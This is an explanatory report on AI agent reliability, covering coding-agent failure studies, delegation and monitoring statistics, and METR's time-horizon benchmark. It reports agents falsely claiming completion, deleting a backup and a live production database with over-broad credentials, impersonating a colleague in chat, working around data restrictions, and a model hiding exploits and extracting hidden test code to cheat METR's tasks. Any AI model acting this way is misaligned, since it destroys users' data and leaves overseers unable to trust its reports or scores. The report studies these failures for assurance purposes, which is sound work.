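# The reliability of AI agents in coding, cybersecurity and delegated work, and when to deploy them

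## What it means for an AI agent to be reliable

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. A chatbot answers a question and leaves the user to act on the answer, whereas an agent edits the files, sends the email or issues the refund itself. Companies use agents to write and run code, look for security flaws and deal with customers, and individuals use them for errands such as making purchases. An agent's reliability is how dependably it does what it should, and avoids doing what it should not, under stated conditions. The conditions matter because good behaviour on a test database is only weak evidence of good behaviour on a live one.

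### One coding task from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. The model acts on the computer only through a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and runs it step by step (Bolin calls it a "harness"). The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current directory, and finally the user's request.

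The model can respond with a message to the user or a request for a tool. Here it requests a shell command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This may repeat hundreds of times, and the model can read other files and write the change along the way. The loop ends when the model responds with a message instead of a tool request. In Bolin's example, the model writes that it has added a diagram of the client/server architecture, and the user replies that the diagram isn't bad but is missing something.

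The agent's product is the changed file, and nothing in the basic loop compares that file with the model's message about it. The model may choose to run tests before it finishes, and the user may look at the result, but the loop ends when the model writes a closing message, whether or not the work is right.

### Two agents with the same score

Capability is what an agent can do on at least some attempts, so an agent can easily be capable of a job without being reliable at it. Suppose a company tries two agents on ten kinds of programming job. Agent A always succeeds at six kinds and always fails at the other four, all of which involve changing the structure of a database. Agent B succeeds six times in ten at every kind. Both will score about 60% on a benchmark that runs each job once.

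A is easier to work with, because the company can give the database jobs to a person and let A do the rest. With B, someone has to check every job, since the chance that B gets the same job right five times in a row is $0.6^5$, or about 8%. Yet B looks more capable, because given five attempts at any job, it succeeds at least once 99% of the time, while A still succeeds at only six kinds of job out of ten.

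Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and their results look more like B. They ran 15 models five times on each task in a customer-service test and a general-assistant test, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed on some of the five runs.

But A's advantage depends on someone knowing which jobs it fails. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 real bugs from open-source Python projects. For almost every bug, either all five of a model's fixes passed the project's tests or none did, which is A's pattern. GPT-5, an older model by now, submitted a fix on all 250 of its runs, and 44% of the fixes worked. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its fixes were wrong. The wrong fixes also resembled each other, so the model was probably repeating one misreading of the bug. An operator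 who reran the agent and looked for disagreement would see very little, and would conclude that the agent was working well.

Consistency is only part of what people want. In *New Paper*, a plain-language essay on the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare the agent to a coworker. A reliable coworker gets things right repeatedly, copes when conditions aren't perfect, admits when they are unsure, and makes mistakes that can usually be fixed. Admitting doubt accurately is called calibration, which means that an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent of type A would flag the database jobs itself.

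### Three ways to fail

A benchmark usually scores a failed task as zero. Failures with the same score can leave the person who delegated the work in very different situations, and some bad outcomes aren't recorded as failures.

The mildest kind of failure is unfinished work. The agent stops early and says so, crashes, or runs out of time. This wastes money, but the user can usually see that the job isn't finished.

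A worse failure is false completion, in which the agent does the task wrongly but reports it as done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines it as a mismatch between the agent's claim and the actual state of the system it was working on. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false completion accounted for 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly announce completion. In a typical case, the agent reads some data, changes nothing, and declares success.

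Current models still report failed work as complete. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models long chains of programming requests, each building on the code the agent had already written, and graded every step with tests that were mostly hidden. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no gap. In another 26%, it named specific failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway. Most of the rest ended with no report. Overall, 65% of steps failed, compared with 57% of those the agent reported as complete without reservation, so a confident report was only weak evidence of success. Failure rates ranged from 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 82% for Grok 4.7. Because a single failed check meant the whole step failed, some of these false completions must be near misses, though they would still surprise anyone who relied on them.

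Another kind of failure is out-of-scope action, where the agent does something outside the task, often while completing the task itself well. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding products to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were junk, and one was an old backup that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products deleted the backup. All three would pass a test that checked only whether the junk was gone.

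Across 500 such scenarios, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model inside it. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. Qu and colleagues planted a trap in every scenario, so these are not rates for ordinary work. Most people don't spell out in the prompt what the agent is allowed to touch, but doing so cut Claude Code's rate from 17.1% to zero in a set of paired scenarios.

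One run can fail in several ways at once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then download it and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the office chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended, the agent had downloaded nothing and its account still had the wrong name.

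### Severity and reversibility

Counting failures is a limited way to measure reliability, partly because the result depends on what counts as a failure. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracks 11 kinds of misbehaviour in coding agents, including unrequested new files, edits to unrelated files and needless changes to the computer's setup. One of its headline results is that an agent modified the user's input in 50.5% of cases. For the code-writing tasks behind that number, the check covers only the docstring, the short description attached to a function. Altering a docstring is a nuisance, but a simple count gives it the same weight as deleting a file.

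Severity is how much damage a failure does, including whether anyone can undo it. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Many managers would prefer the first even if it failed more often. Rabanser and colleagues calculate their safety score with the usual formula, which multiplies the probability of a failure by its severity. They keep that score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would look fine in an average.

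Whether a mistake can be undone depends on where the agent is working as much as on the agent itself. In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles car-rental bookings. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* retells the founder's account. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it hit a problem with credentials and tried to fix it on its own. It used an access token with much broader permissions than anyone intended. A single call to the cloud provider deleted a storage volume that also held the backups, and the newest remaining restore point was months old. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. If the backups had been stored elsewhere, the company could have recovered from the same mistake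 in an afternoon.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make an agent reliable, since an agent that is always right is also consistent and can safely be certain of everything. They think high-stakes autonomous work would need somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before the remaining failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents are on course for it. This range is their judgement rather than a derived result. At 99.9%, an agent still fails about ten times in 10,000 tasks, and whether that is acceptable depends on what those failures are.

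### How errors compound over many steps

Long tasks make high accuracy harder to reach. If a task needs $N$ steps, all of which must be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^N$. At 95% per step, the chance of completing a twenty-step task is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so the agent fails nearly two such tasks in three.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
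|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

People often quote this calculation, usually without stating its assumptions. It also requires a clear definition of a step, which is one reason evaluators often measure a task by how long it would take a person. The result depends mostly on two assumptions.

The first is that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. But an agent could misunderstand 5% of its tasks from the outset, get every step of those wrong, and do everything else perfectly. It would then succeed on 95% of steps and also on 95% of whole tasks. Real agents' errors are correlated. In the chains that Zeng and colleagues tested, a step passed 70.2% of the time after a passed step and 14.1% of the time after a failed one. Part of that gap must come from pooling strong models with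 weak ones and easy chains with hard ones. Still, every step starts from code the agent left behind, so earlier errors very likely cause some of the later failures.

The other assumption is that the agent never recovers from an error. If a check catches and repairs half of all errors as they happen, success per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and success over twenty steps rises from 36% to 60%. Wang and colleagues use a fuller model, in which a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run carrying an error has a 5% chance of becoming unrecoverable at each step. If the agent never repairs an error, about 10% of runs are still recoverable after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, about 60% are. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, but they show that the repair rate largely determines the result over long runs.

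*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) demonstrates a system that splits a task into the smallest possible pieces and corrects errors as it goes. The researchers assumed that the steps were known beforehand, which is seldom true of a programming project or an office job. So the compounding calculation is best treated as a baseline for what happens when nobody, including the agent, notices any errors.

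### Evidence before wider use

Assurance is the evidence that a system is good enough for a stated use, and the work of producing that evidence. A deployment gate is a decision point at which an agent must meet stated evidence requirements before it gets wider use or more permissions. For example, a company might let an agent propose code changes straight away but require a record of test results before the agent may apply changes itself.

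Aircraft certification is the familiar model for demonstrating reliability. Manufacturers must produce the evidence before an aircraft enters service, and the worse a failure would be, the rarer they must show it to be. The strictest category in the US aviation rule *14 CFR 25.4* (FAA, 2024) is "extremely improbable", which describes a failure not expected to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. For catastrophic failures, Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of less than one per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to log that many hours, so engineers can't establish such a rate with test flights alone and must also analyze how the parts fail.

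It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI agents. Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this definition requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known pattern of demands and fixed operating conditions, none of which agents currently have. They recommend a looser standard, in which an agent must reach minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves from a trial to live use, with stricter requirements the less a human reviews. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable for autonomous work.

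After losing the database, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the whole industry was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building the safety architecture for them, Live Science reported. Crane was understandably angry, but one incident can't establish a trend. Evidence about agents is also growing, and people still review much of what agents produce before it takes effect. Judging whether Crane is right in general requires data on whether companies and individuals are handing work to agents faster than evidence about those agents accumulates.

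## How quickly agents are being given work, and how they are checked

Crane's complaint is about how quickly delegation to agents is growing compared with the checks on them. A proper test would follow the same users over time and track how much they delegate, including how long agents run unattended, what agents may do without asking, and how many people use them. It would also track published tests, monitoring and human review.

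Checks don't have to grow in proportion to use, though. One good test of an agent is equally useful to all its users, and software can monitor other software cheaply. It is also reasonable to give agents more freedom as they become more reliable. It would be worrying if agents took more and more actions that nobody checks when there is little evidence about their reliability.

### Run length and automatic approval

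Much of the public data on delegation comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each stretch of work from when the agent started until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest stretches grew. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and the new users brought different work.

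The near-doubling is real, but it applies to only one stretch of work in a thousand. The doubling of users probably mattered more, because twice as many people delegating the usual 45 seconds of work adds far more to the total.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in over 40%. These figures compare newer and more experienced users over the same period, so the overall rate could have stayed flat or fallen as beginners joined. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of stretches of work against 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems plausible, particularly since people who click "approve"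 all day stop paying close attention, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges.

Anthropic's own conclusion is nearly the opposite of Crane's. It sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this partly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest stretches of autonomous work in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments, and that all three companies sell agents.

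Anthropic accepts that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures human working time and the other measures the agent's running time. A bigger problem is that METR's estimate assumes a 50% success rate. An agent that fails half of its five-hour tasks has a capability overhang, but that doesn't justify letting it do them unsupervised. Anthropic's internal records are better support, although the users worked for the company that makes the product. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

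A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The share of sessions spent deploying, configuring and running software grew from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A mistake in deployment can reach customers, so this shift may affect risk more than the length of a run does.

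The study covers only interactive sessions, with a person at the keyboard. Anthropic says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity and that measuring it is a priority for future work. The omission is unfortunate because one would expect delegation to grow faster than checking especially when agents run unattended.

Developers are building tools that let agents work with less supervision. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves when to act, so the length of a single run is not a very meaningful measure for them. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists features of Claude Code and Codex, such as scheduled and background work, that let a person step in only when something fails. However, the existence of these features doesn't show how many people use them.

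### More agents, more users

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of delegation, though companies often use it. An October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. The measure also counts code the same whether or not an engineer reviewed it carefully.

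The share of projects on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, according to Anthropic. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic built this index from internal records such as Slack messages, so the exact percentage deserves some caution, but the rise is too large to be a quirk of measurement. The company found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

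Agents are also reaching people who have never written code. According to CNA, Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, within a month and a half. On December 2, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune. Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Setting up an account takes much less trust than giving an agent access to one's inbox, so these launches are better evidence of wider access to agents than of greater trust in them.

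Surveys differ widely on how far businesses have adopted agents, mostly because they ask different questions. In Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), 59.5% of 200 senior leaders said their organisations already ran agents autonomously in production, meaning on live systems. Caylent sells help with putting agents into production. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), published the same month, only 15% of organisations had scaled up coordinated use of several agents across departments. Both figures can be true, since a company with one unattended agent would count in the first but not the second.

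### What developers disclose about their tests

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of what developers disclose about their agents. It covers public information on 30 widely used general-purpose agents as of December 31, 2025. Developers had four weeks to correct that information.

| Public information about the 30 agents | Number of agents |
|---|---|
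| Released or given major agent features in 2024–2025 | 24 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A safety document (system card) for the agent itself | 4 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Several other products run on models that have system cards, but tests of a model only partly cover an agent built on it. Leon Staufer, the lead author, said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that critical behaviour comes from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, no test of the model alone would have revealed the weaknesses in the company's setup.

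Developers disclosed the least about business products. Staufer and colleagues found no public information on 66% of the safety items they looked for among agents for company workflows, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. An outside firm had done penetration testing on HubSpot's Breeze, for example, but the researchers found no published method or results. Responsibility is also split between HubSpot, which can't foresee every use of Breeze, and its customers, who can't inspect the underlying model. The browser agent Perplexity Comet had the highest autonomy in the Index, but the researchers found no agent-specific safety evaluation for it.

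An empty entry means that a developer published nothing, though it may have run tests in private. Staufer and colleagues did no testing of their own, and only four developers sent substantive comments. But customers can't rely on private results, so for anyone outside the company the practical effect is similar to no tests having been run.

The Index can't show whether disclosure is improving, because the criteria for inclusion have changed so much since the 2024 edition that Staufer and colleagues describe the new one as a revision rather than a repeat. It also predates some changes at the largest labs. Soni reported that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI and said it would regularly publish reports on such behaviour. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described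 agents that had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic presents it as part of an effort to publish such reports more often, in addition to the system cards it issues with each model and its risk reports every three to six months.

These reports are useful, and they are some evidence that assurance is improving. But they list incidents rather than test results, so they don't show how likely an agent is to misbehave on a customer's task. Both companies were also already among the most open in the Index.

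### Checks while agents work

Some checks happen during the work, where they are harder to see from outside. For its autonomy study, Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls, which are actions that customers' agents requested through its public interface. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the data by hand for privacy reasons. It also couldn't see what customers did with the results, so some actions may have received more review than it detected.

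These averages are fairly reassuring, although 0.8% of a million actions is still about 8,000 that can't be undone. Human involvement also fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people tend to check least closely on the tasks where errors can compound the most.

Company surveys give similar figures for human involvement. Humans check more than two-thirds of agent decisions, according to a survey by the monitoring company Dynatrace that Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026) summarises. Gravitee's *2.4 million AI agents operating at major firms with no human oversight* (2026) reports that a third of agents have no human in the loop. These figures are only loosely comparable, because Anthropic counted actions, Dynatrace asked about decisions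 and Gravitee counted agents. Gravitee, which sells software for controlling agents, also extrapolated from a survey of 750 technology leaders to a total of 2,445,553 unsupervised agents, which is far more precise than such a survey can support. Eight in ten organisations in its survey felt pressure to deploy agents before security was fully in place.

Companies that want people to review their agents' work often can't review all of it. In a survey of 400 executives by MIT Technology Review Insights, presented in Snowflake's *Putting Agentic Analytics to Work*, only 24% said they could evaluate all the findings their data-analysis agents produced. Most prioritized findings by risk or checked them when they had time.

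Anthropic uses automated systems to check its agents' work at scale. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed that labs publish figures on how well they oversee their own agents, and it released some of its own. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in the month. A second system examined the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 a week reached a human.

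Monitoring here has clearly kept up with use, at least in the sense that it covers everything. We can't tell how well it works from the number of blocked actions, because that number doesn't include harmful actions that got through. People see about one flagged record in 2,000, so the monitoring depends almost entirely on the automated reviewers being right. Few companies that use agents are likely to have anything comparable.

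### Releasing changes on automated tests alone

VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, asked companies whether they would let automated tests replace human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents either already allowed certain changes to live systems on automated evaluation alone or were building towards it within a year. In July the figure was 75%.

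The 56% consists of 32% who already allowed unreviewed changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were building towards allowing them. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. Among all 140 August respondents, including those without autonomous agents, 47% allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them.

An earlier wave, in June, had 157 respondents from companies with at least 100 employees. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* puts the June figure at 66%. The July wave had 108 respondents, according to Renascence. All three samples were self-selected, and VentureBeat drew the July and August samples separately from its readers and panel members, so it wasn't asking the same companies again.

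The fall from 75% to 56% is probably not due to sampling chance alone. If the samples were random and nearly all the July respondents deployed agents, the true fall would be between about 7 and 31 points. This calculation doesn't account for the possibility that different sorts of people answered each time.

Plumb considers one such difference, the share of respondents who make the final decision on AI purchases, which rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. This change can't explain the fall. Decision-makers were more permissive than other respondents in both months, so having more of them should have raised the August total slightly. The figure also fell among decision-makers themselves, from 88% to 61%.

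Other differences between the companies surveyed could explain much of the fall in unreviewed releases. Over the same month, the share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. So many companies are unlikely to have adopted a new testing tool in a few weeks, so the August survey probably reached a different set of companies.

The June figure is inconclusive because it's unclear which respondents it covers. If the 66% covers only companies with autonomous agents, the drop from June to August is 10 points, which could be due to chance, and July looks like an outlier. If it covers all respondents, the comparable August figure is 47%, and the drop is 19 points.

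Practices also seem unlikely to have changed within one month. Companies that had already built a system for unreviewed releases would have had to switch it off, whereas a company can change its plan for next year in a single meeting. The most likely explanation is a mixture of different respondents and more cautious plans. Plumb says that the results do not necessarily show a change across the wider market.

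VentureBeat argues more broadly that companies are giving agents control faster than they are coming to trust their tests. Machine Learning Times reports that in June only one respondent in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation, while two-thirds allowed unreviewed releases or were building towards them. These answers are compatible, because a company can distrust automated tests in general and still sensibly let them approve a low-risk change that takes a minute to reverse.

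In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed internal testing and then failed in front of customers within the past year, up from about 50% in June and July. A single failure counts, so a company running fifty agents is much more likely to report one than a company running two, and the figure can't be converted into a failure rate. It does show that passing a company's own tests often isn't enough. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a similar result from the communications company Sinch, in which 74% of large enterprises had withdrawn an agent. Withdrawals are partly good news because somebody noticed the problem and could act on it, but the agents were already in use by then.

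### Which parts of the gap are measured

Growth in the use of agents has been measured unevenly. Before-and-after figures exist for Claude Code's users and longest runs, agent activity on GitHub, and the work that Claude leads inside Anthropic, but most of them come from Anthropic studying its own product. Outsiders have measured the lack of published safety tests, but only at the end of 2025.

The claim that agents are gaining freedom faster than the evidence about them grows is an inference, because nobody has measured that evidence twice by the same method. The inference is reasonable for business and browser agents, which often have high autonomy and whose developers disclosed little to begin with. It is weaker for the largest labs, which published more during 2026 and, at Anthropic at least, screen every action on the main internal platform. Repeating the Agent Index with the same products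 and criteria would do much to settle the question, as would figures on automatic approval by month instead of by user experience. Even the growth in use of unattended agents is mostly a guess.

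## Measuring the length of task an agent can complete

METR defines an agent's time horizon as the time humans take to do tasks that the agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. The figure of nearly five hours that Anthropic cited for Claude Opus 4.5 was a 50% time horizon, meaning the model was predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take humans that long.

METR's time-horizon chart is probably the best-known picture of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR measures something much narrower than whether AI can replace knowledge workers, though Transformer notes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of them.

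### From human working time to a success curve

METR first times people on each task. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that three people finish in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours counts as three hours long. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

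Each task must be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier problems.

Next, METR picks a scaffold for the agent using a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. Software scores each run as a success or failure. Human reviewers then examine any runs that look like cheating and rescore them if necessary.

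Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, to predict success from the logarithm of human time:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. If $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is the point where $\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t) = \ln 4$, which gives

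$$h_{80} = h \cdot 2^{-1.39/\beta}.$$

METR therefore reads both horizons from a fitted curve and doesn't need tasks of exactly those lengths. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

### The November 2026 update

METR's newest results, from November 20, 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which evaluates public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. The new tasks include more open-ended work and some tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still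 improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

METR tried to measure judgement directly. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluation designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless the bar was lower than usefulness. The second suggests that judgement is improving, though from a low level.

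The difference may arise because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is much easier when software can tell whether an attempt succeeded. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is harder because its results may take months to appear. The same difficulty affects measurement, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the reliability research behind the "coworker" comparison, welcomed the more creative tests but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

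### Growth on the earlier tasks

Most published horizons come from METR's earlier set of tasks. METR (2026) revised that set in January, increasing it from 170 tasks to 228, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the new estimates. It also includes a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Lee (2026) took from METR's website for *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

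| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

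METR corrected a mistake in its analysis in March 2026, so its current figures for the older models may differ a little from these.

The growth is far too large to be noise, since even the top of GPT-4's interval is a small fraction of the bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's. The pace is less certain. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the revised ones. For models since 2024, it was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the revised ones. So changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. It also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. A horizon therefore depends on the tasks used to measure it, and METR thinks the tasks it added have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

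Comparisons between neighbouring models are even less reliable. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee points out that an interval of 5 to 66 hours is too wide to tell whether progress really accelerated or the jump is a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

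### Reading the 80% figure

Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours at 50% success but only about 70 minutes at 80%. In the formula, this roughly tenfold gap implies a $\beta$ of about 0.41, which predicts about 70% success on three-hour tasks.

The 80% figure is an average over tasks, so the agent won't necessarily succeed four times in five on a given 70-minute task. METR illustrates this with GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% average is therefore close to its actual success rate on only some of the tasks with mixed results.

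GPT-5 thus behaved like agent A from the earlier example on about two-thirds of these tasks and like agent B on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would help with the tasks where its results varied, but not with those it always failed. "Every time" slightly overstates its consistency, because METR runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of success would pass all six runs about half the time.

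Claude Opus 4.6 shows a similar gap between what an agent can do and what it does reliably. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, the model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Anyone who delegated one of these tasks without knowing whether it was among those four would still have to check the result.

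The average also depends on METR's selection of tasks. If a company's 70-minute jobs resemble the tasks an agent always fails, the agent's success rate there could be close to zero even though METR's estimate is correct. If the work is repetitive and well specified, the agent might succeed much more than 80% of the time. Because the horizon doesn't measure this difference, the company would need to find out which kind of work it has before delegating it unsupervised.

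METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more tasks to measure one. It says the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher percentages.

### When agents cheat on the test

Reward hacking means scoring well on a test by exploiting it instead of doing the task as intended. It is a problem for any benchmark, but it can change a time horizon greatly because the estimate for a strong model depends on a few long tasks.

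The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

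| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

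The right treatment is unclear because it depends on why the model cheated. If it cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't do, discarding those runs removes failures and overstates its ability. Counting them as failures understates its ability if it could have done the tasks honestly. Discarding runs also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

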